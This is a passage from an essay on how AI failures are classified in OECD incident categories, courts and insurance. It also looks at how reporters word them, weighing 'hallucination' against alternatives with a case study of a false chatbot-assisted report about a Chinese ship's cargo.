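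The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, sorts events by their consequences. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't is an "AI hazard".

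By this test, the ship case is a hazard, because officials stopped the boarding and there are no reports that anyone was hurt. CNN's headline used the phrase "close call". If the boarding had gone ahead and someone had died, the same false report would have led to an incident. The category depends on what happened after the report, so it doesn't show how the false statement arose. Whether Minab is an AI incident depends on whether AI contributed to the strike, for example if staff relied on Maven to warn them about old records.

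The hazard category also groups near misses with events in which nothing has gone wrong. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. One entry, *Deployment of AI-Powered Autonomous Vessels to Track Chinese Ghost Fleets*, concerns crewless boats that a San Diego company launched to watch for illegal fishing. The monitor labels it a hazard because the boats could plausibly contribute to a future clash. The ship case would get the same label, although it is much better evidence about risk, because a false report actually got through several stages and investigators could learn from it which checks failed and which one worked.

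The labels are not very consistent. AI generates them, and it classified two of the four news articles about the boats as describing a hazard and the other two as background information. Counting hazards by article would give a different total from counting them by event.

An event's category also does not always reflect its severity. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025) describes a test in which chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The monitor treats this as harm to communities, which would make it an incident, while a false report that nearly sent armed personnel aboard a foreign ship remains a hazard.

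Near misses are probably underrepresented in any such collection. The monitor relies on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A missile strike on a school will reach the news within hours, but an office that quietly corrects a false report may never tell anyone. The ship case happened in the spring and became public in September only because people spoke to CNN anonymously.

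### Whether the label matters in court

A risk estimate may also need to include legal costs. The best-known case about a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The decision doesn't contain the word "hallucination".

Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within days. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page on the airline's website that stated the policy correctly.

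Moffatt had to prove five things: that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found all five. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He decided that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or in a chatbot's answer. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

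Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. It may have been a language model that made up a rule, which would probably be a hallucination, or an older program that repeated a line someone had forgotten to update. Rivers didn't need to know which it was to award 650.88 dollars in damages. Interest and fees brought the total to 812.02 dollars. The decision has limited authority because, as Business Law Today points out, it did not come from a court.

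In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a judge in the US state of Georgia reached the opposite result. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. This was clearly a hallucination, but Walters lost his defamation claim. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings about inaccurate output, doubted the answer, soon established that it was false and never published it. The judge also found that Walters had not shown negligence by OpenAI and had suffered no damages.

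The outcomes differ largely because Moffatt reasonably believed the chatbot and lost money, while the journalist checked the claim before it could do any harm. The same facts would matter in estimating severity and detection. The legal claims also differed, so the cases don't establish a general rule that warnings protect a company.

In a more recent German ruling, which Voss dates to May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that the summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams. The court held Google liable because it treated the summaries as Google's own statements and not as search results from other people's websites, for which search engines have more protection.

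Stanciuc (2026) suggested in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the decision could affect every AI service that answers questions, if it stands. Google announced an appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Headline writers called the summaries "false claims" or "lies", and Voss called them "hallucinations". Liability depended less on these labels than on the claims being false and the court attributing them to Google.

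Lawyers who file fabricated citations face a different kind of penalty. Voss describes an order that fined two attorneys more than $110,000 for briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The type of falsehood matters here in one practical way, because a judge can easily confirm that a case doesn't exist. But lawyers are responsible for checking what they file, and an invented case is as unacceptable from an AI as from a junior colleague.

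Customers, like the courts, may not care about the label. Foley & Lardner write that people rarely distinguish an AI system's mistake from false information from the company itself. They also write that people forgive human mistakes more readily than AI ones, which would make "AI error" a more damaging description than "error" for the same event. They cite no study for either claim, and the two claims are hard to reconcile.

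### Insurance terms

The label could matter more in insurance, because an insurer can write any definition into a policy. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds one to a business's liability policy can refuse certain claims that arise from generative AI. The exclusions depend on the kind of technology, so an insurer would probably treat an invented court case and a misread manifest alike. But if a chatbot and a screening classifier both mistook water pipe for weapons components, the exclusion might apply only to the chatbot.

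Some insurers cover AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that can pay out when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. To claim on that kind of policy, a business needs good records of the system's error rate before and after the loss. If a chatbot had always been wrong 5 percent of the time, one expensive mistake might not be enough for a claim.

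An insurance policy that covered "losses caused by AI hallucination" without defining the term could easily lead to a dispute. In the invented version of the ship case where a trader lies about the pumps and the chatbot repeats the lie, the business could claim under the world definition because the output was false, while the insurer could refuse under the source definition because the output matched what the chatbot had received. A buyer can avoid this dispute by asking for wording that covers any false output, whatever its cause.

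## Wording a report of an AI failure

An insurer can define its terms in the policy, but journalists and investigators usually write for people who will never see a definition and have to rely on what they already take "hallucination" or "error" to mean. Style guides offer some help, but less than a writer might hope.

### What style guides advise

Many English-language newsrooms follow the stylebook of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency. In 2023 AP added guidance on AI and ten key terms. Meir announced the additions in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. The guidance tells journalists to avoid attributing human characteristics to AI systems or using gendered pronouns for them. The announcement mentions the tendency of these models "to generate inaccurate responses" but does not use the word "hallucination".

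*AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) lists three new entries in the expanded AI chapter that AP published in May 2026: "AI agent", "AI slop" (low-quality, mass-produced content) and "vibe coding" (using AI tools to help write computer code). "Hallucination" isn't one of them, though the chapter may cover the word elsewhere. AP wants writers who use "AI agent" to explain what the technology does in the case at hand, and those who use "vibe coding" to keep it inside quotations and use clearer language elsewhere. A reporter could treat "hallucination" the same way, quoting it when a source uses it and otherwise describing what the system produced.

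The Inclusive Naming Initiative, which publishes lists of technology terms to replace, advises writers to replace "hallucinate" when possible. It says the word helps the owners of language models "to evade responsibility" and stigmatises people with mental illness. Its suggested replacements include "inaccurate information", "factual error", "false positive" and "distortion".

These terms are not interchangeable. "False positive" would fit a report of nuclear components on a ship that has none, but it makes no sense for the court quotation in the Deloitte report, because nobody was screening anything. "Distortion" doesn't fit the quotation either, since there was no original wording to distort. An editor who chose a replacement from this list without checking the facts could easily make a report less accurate.

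### The case against the word

One complaint is that "hallucination" implies a mind. A person who hallucinates has a perceptual experience with no external cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (2024), the philosophers Pantsar and Fabry argue that the word is a failed metaphor because there is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences. Chatbots also produce language, which cognitive scientists usually treat as a kind of action, so a failure of perception is the wrong comparison. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination in people, so the metaphor explains one unclear thing by another.

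In a footnote to its technical report on GPT-4, which Pantsar and Fabry quote, OpenAI acknowledged that the term "hallucination" may suggest human traits and lead to "incorrect mental models of how the model learns", but it kept using the term.

Technical language is full of such metaphors, and most do little harm. People talk about computer viruses without thinking that computers get sick, and they could learn "hallucination" as a technical term in the same way. Pantsar and Fabry reply that some readers may take the word literally, because people readily attribute beliefs and feelings to a machine that converses with them. That is a fair point, since chatbots are much more likely than laptops to cause this confusion. But the evidence they cite that people understand everyday mental terms differently is about words such as "pain" and "lying", so applying it to "hallucination" is an inference.

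Terms such as "hallucination" also remain in use in both a narrow technical sense and an everyday sense with broader human associations. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni call this "strategic polysemy" in a 2026 conference paper (abstract reprinted in Language Log, 2026). A company could benefit from the human associations in its advertising and fall back on the technical definition when someone objects.

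Another complaint about "hallucination" is that it makes a defect sound like a personality trait. In *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the term "appalling" because it presents objectively wrong results as "idiosyncratic quirks of the system". If an accounting program added 2 percent to every invoice, customers would call it a bug and demand a correction. They might be more patient if the maker said the program "sometimes hallucinates".

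Tshilidzi Marwala makes a similar argument in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* (2025). He writes that the word makes the problem sound "unknowable and uncontrollable", which distracts from causes such as poor training data and missing fact checks. The AI researcher Usama Fayyad prefers "errors" because, as he says in Northeastern University's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they 'hallucinate'?*, "we can explain why they make errors". We can explain why chatbots make errors in general, but much less often why one produced a particular false sentence, so a writer who chose "error" to suggest a known cause would be claiming too much in the case of the ship.

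Pearson (2024), in *Why "Hallucination"?*, objects that the word presents a falsehood as an exception in output that otherwise reports reality accurately. This is misleading about how the system works, because a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process. But falsehoods can still be exceptions in the sense of being infrequent, as when a chatbot answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. A report should give the error rate if anyone has measured it.

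The complaint about responsibility is the most important one for a failure report. Readers who learn that a chatbot hallucinated will probably ask what is wrong with it before they ask who sold it, chose it or passed on its answer. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) want writers to make clear that these systems are "products—not people". People expect a manufacturer to answer for a faulty product.

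Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, go further and object to sentences that make the system the actor, because these obscure the people who build and use it. They reject "mistakes" as well as "hallucinating", so they would not accept "AI mistake" in The Maritime Executive's headline. They recommend describing what people use a system to do, often including its input and output.

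In Brittiney V's post about the ship, "the machine" combined the data and "decided" that the ship was carrying nuclear components. Following Bender and Inie, she could have written that an analyst used a chatbot to interpret intelligence about the ship, and that the output wrongly described the cargo. This wording is longer, but it makes clear that a person was involved. It also suggests that the subject of the sentence matters more than the choice between "hallucination" and "error", since "the chatbot made an error" and "the chatbot hallucinated" both leave out the analyst.

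Some critics suspect that the industry adopted the word "hallucination" to avoid blame. Pearson, who found this theory appealing, traced the term back to 1982, when the researcher John Tait complained about the "hallucination of matches" by a program that found expected content in a text regardless of what the text said. Companies may benefit from the word now, but researchers were using it decades before companies had chatbots to defend.

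### The case for keeping it

The simplest reason to keep "hallucination" is that many readers know the word. A headline writer can use it to say in one word that an AI system produced something false. But readers may not all take it to mean the same thing, since even researchers disagree about its meaning.

A better reason to use "hallucination" is that the word can warn readers about falsehoods that look convincing. *Why Your Data Scientists Will Struggle With AI Hallucinations* responds to a data scientist who wanted to call these outputs errors. It argues that an error in statistics is a deviation from a known value, so it is easy to measure and detect. Someone reading a fluent paragraph about a ship has no known value to compare it with.

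Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"* describes some AI-generated answers that impressed the writer at first but contained misleading, sweeping claims and made-up references credited to well-known experts. The answers sounded authoritative, so the writer thought a beginner might not notice the errors. Tait had the same worry in 1982. He refused to call a program robust if it got a text completely wrong "without leaving any indication that it has had difficulty".

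"Error" doesn't give this warning, and "hallucination" gives it only to readers who already know that hallucinations can sound sensible. Others may expect something absurd, such as the claim that Mars has 2.5 billion inhabitants, an example from Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023). They might not think to doubt a plausible sentence about steel tubes.

A writer can also give the warning directly by reporting that the chatbot stated a falsehood without any sign of doubt. This works only if the writer has seen the output, and in the ship case the output is not public.

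### What each substitute loses

In the Undark article, Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu proposed "bullshit" as a replacement for "hallucination". The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it.

Michael Townsen Hicks and two co-authors developed the idea in 2024. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which is not. They conclude that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. Pantsar and Fabry object that even soft bullshit, as defined, assumes a speaker with an agenda, and that a chatbot has none.

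Calling a chatbot's false statement "bullshit" also has a practical drawback, because the word may not tell readers that the statement was false. Hicks and his co-authors write in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that a chatbot is bullshitting "even when it says true things". On that view, the false report about the ship and a correct one from the same chatbot would both be bullshit. "Hallucination" has the same problem in KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS*, which compares a language model to someone who constantly hallucinates oases in a desert that sometimes has them, so some of the hallucinations would be correct.

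Other substitutes are too broad or too narrow. Bender and Inie propose "undesirable output", and Pantsar and Fabry suggest "undesired" along with "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" and "wrong". But a true statement can also be undesirable. For example, if a ship really were carrying weapons components, its owner would not want a chatbot to report them.

Pantsar and Fabry have doubts even about "error". They think "issue" may be more accurate for an occasional falsehood, because developers design language models to be right most of the time. But someone who reads about "an AI issue" can't tell whether the chatbot was wrong, slow or offline.

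Marwala suggests the terms "data-driven fabrication", "model confabulation" and "factual inconsistency". He also asks writers to avoid "psychiatric poetry", which seems inconsistent with suggesting "confabulation", a clinical term.

| Word | What it tells the reader | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The output was wrong | Whether it looked convincing |
| Mistake | Someone or something got it wrong | Whether that was the system or a person |
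| Inaccurate information | A statement doesn't match the facts | The difference between a wrong figure and an invented source |
| Fabrication | The content has no basis in any source | Misreadings and falsehoods copied from a source |
| Confabulation | Something false filled a gap | A single meaning, since researchers use it in several senses |
| Bullshit | The process doesn't depend on truth | The difference between true and false output |
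| Undesirable output | Somebody didn't want this result | Whether it was false |
| Factual inconsistency | Two things disagree | Which of them is wrong |
| Misidentification | A real thing went into the wrong category | Things that never existed |

Researchers have not settled on a replacement. In the 2024 survey of 171 practitioners by Venkit and colleagues, about 40 percent chose "fabrication", but a survey of researchers' preferences doesn't show which word readers understand best. "Fabrication" suits Deloitte's invented quotation but not an old record that a chatbot copied accurately. Some readers may also think the word implies an intention to deceive.

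Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms were widespread and increasing in work on language models. A reporter who avoids "hallucination" will therefore keep finding it in sources and may have to explain it anyway.

### Hallucinations in articles by people

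Some researchers also apply the word "hallucination" to human mistakes. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,000 online articles from the summer of 2025 for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran the articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, which flagged about 9 percent as partly or fully AI-generated. They then checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written, and found at least one hallucination in 41 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second.

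The researchers define a hallucination as output that is fluent and coherent but factually incorrect or unfaithful to its source. Most published news is fluent, so in practice this definition covers almost any factual error. One AI-flagged article said that 52 percent of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, when the figure was 19 percent. Another quoted a local official, but the researchers could not find the quotations in the meeting transcript. In a third, a newspaper writing about its own history said it prints five days a week, when it prints only two.

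Few people would call it a hallucination if a reporter typed the wrong number of days, so "Five percent of the human-written articles contained a factual error" would report the same result more clearly. But the researchers were right to use one term for both groups of articles. If they had counted "hallucinations" in one group and "errors" in the other, readers could not have been sure that both counts used the same standard.

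Russell and colleagues conclude that the AI-flagged articles were 8.2 times more likely to contain hallucinations than the human-labelled ones. The gap is real, but only five human-labelled articles contained any, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 20. AI may not account for the whole gap. Pangram flagged a larger share of articles at smaller newspapers, which may have fewer editors to catch errors from any source.

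### Whether the wording changes what readers think

Most of the arguments about "hallucination" assume that the word affects how readers judge a failure. To test this directly, researchers would give people accounts that differ only in that word, then measure whom they blame, how serious they think the failure was and how far they would trust the system. Experiments that do this for "hallucination" and "error" are hard to find, and the nearest evidence is about other kinds of wording.

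In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of human-like language in general. They gave 954 people descriptions of fictional AI systems, in either human-like or plain terms, and asked about trust. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the systems described in human-like terms, although the results varied with the type of system. Bender, who was one of the researchers, later wrote in an article with Inie that such language "promotes misplaced trust", a claim that does not fit well with this finding. But the descriptions presented products, not failures, so a word for a false statement, such as "hallucination", could still have a different effect.

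Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with higher competence than "decision support systems" or even "machine learning". If that carries over to failures, readers might be more surprised by an "AI error" than by a "software error", because they expected more of the system.

Many other studies examine how human a system seems, which depends on much more than the word a news story uses for a failure. An earlier version of Ibrahim and Cheng's paper (2025) cites user studies that link this impression to trust, reliance and the disclosure of sensitive information. Some of the work the paper discusses examines the names and simulated personalities of assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

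Experiments on labels for AI-written news are closer in design, because people judge identical text with and without the label. Russell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which readers found an article less credible when they learned that a machine wrote it. Yet such labels often don't make the text less persuasive. A test of "hallucination" should therefore measure what readers do as well as what they say, for instance whether they rely on the chatbot for another question.

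The experiment should also vary the subject of the sentence separately from the noun. Half of the readers would see "hallucination" and half "error", and within each half, some would read about "a chatbot" and others about "an analyst who used a chatbot". The experiment could then show which change shifts the blame. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 1,600 readers for each noun to detect a rise from 50 to 55 percent in the share who blame the analyst.

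Some evidence from outside journalism suggests that a label can affect what people check. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file, which caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. In Shaw's paraphrase of the company's initial analysis, it had validated its code in February and released only data that night. Treating the file as "data" may have made a full test seem unnecessary, though the label did not cause the flaw. Shaw cites the case to show that engineers check data less often than code.

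### The facts a report should state

A writer who states the underlying facts doesn't have to rely on a label. The table lists eight facts that a report of an AI failure should include, along with what is publicly known about the ship.

| Fact | The Chinese ship |
|---|---|
| Task | An analyst used a chatbot to interpret intelligence related to the ship's manifest, then used AI to format the answer as a report |
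| Input | Public information and signals intelligence; the prompt and the documents are not public |
| Output | A claim that linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme; the exact words are not public |
| Truth | The chatbot's identification was wrong; the real cargo is not public |
| Evidence | Anonymous sources who spoke to CNN; no official confirmation |
| Who relied on it | The analyst, then the forces that prepared to board |
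| Who checked it | Officials who looked more closely just before the planned boarding |
| What followed | The officials stopped the operation |

The report should also include what is unknown. If the input was never published and the report omits that fact, readers might assume that the chatbot misread a clear manifest.

When accounts conflict, a report needs particular care with the truth and the evidence for it. Shaw proposes a format for software engineers that would also suit an investigator. For each property of a program, the engineers record its value, their confidence in that value and its source, and a property can have several entries. An investigator could enter the ship's cargo as "nuclear components", with the chatbot as the source and no remaining confidence. A second entry would be "something else", with CNN's sources as the source and moderate confidence. If an inspection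 record turned up later, it would become a third entry, and the first two could stay.

Investigators who use "hallucination" should define it where it first appears. Shaw retells an old case in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was to "leave all controlled variables as they were". The system engineers meant conditions such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean software values such as a valve setting. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve to add catalyst, and the reactor overheated. A contract that limits "hallucinations" to 1 percent of answers could fail in the same way if the supplier and the buyer define the word differently.

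A news story has less room, but its headline and first sentence can still cover most of the important facts. Raw Story's headline was "US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war' inventing nuclear smuggling threat". Its opening sentence had a chatbot's "bad guess" nearly dragging the country "into a shooting war with China". A version closer to the public evidence would be:

> US prepared to board Chinese ship over false AI-assisted report, sources say
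>
> US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East this spring after an analyst relied on a chatbot that wrongly linked the ship's cargo to a nuclear weapons programme, people familiar with the episode told CNN.

"Prepared to board" describes what the forces did, while "almost started a war" was one source's opinion of what might have followed. "Relied on" makes clear that both the analyst and the chatbot played a part. "Wrongly linked" is accurate whether the chatbot made up the connection or took it from bad intelligence, while "inventing" is accurate only if the chatbot made it up. "Smuggling" would need evidence that somebody was hiding the cargo. The next sentence of the story should explain that officials stopped the operation and that CNN could not identify the cargo.

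The Los Angeles radio station KABC described the failure more accurately than Raw Story did. KABC's *AI Error Nearly Led U.S. Military to Intercept Chinese Ship* (2026) opens by attributing the near-interception to an intelligence report that "incorrectly identified its cargo". This wording is accurate and does not rely on a theory about the chatbot. The headline is weaker because "AI error" leaves out the analyst.

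If the query records become public, a reporter could replace "relied on a chatbot that wrongly linked its cargo" with more exact wording. The table gives wording for four hypothetical findings.

| What the records show | Wording for the story |
|---|---|
| Nothing the chatbot received mentioned a nuclear programme | "relied on a chatbot that fabricated a nuclear link" |
| A trader lied about the cargo in an intercepted call | "relied on a chatbot that repeated a trader's lie" |
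| A message about nuclear components concerned another ship | "relied on a chatbot that confused two ships" |
| The analyst's question assumed that there were nuclear parts on board | "asked a chatbot which nuclear parts the ship was carrying and believed the answer" |
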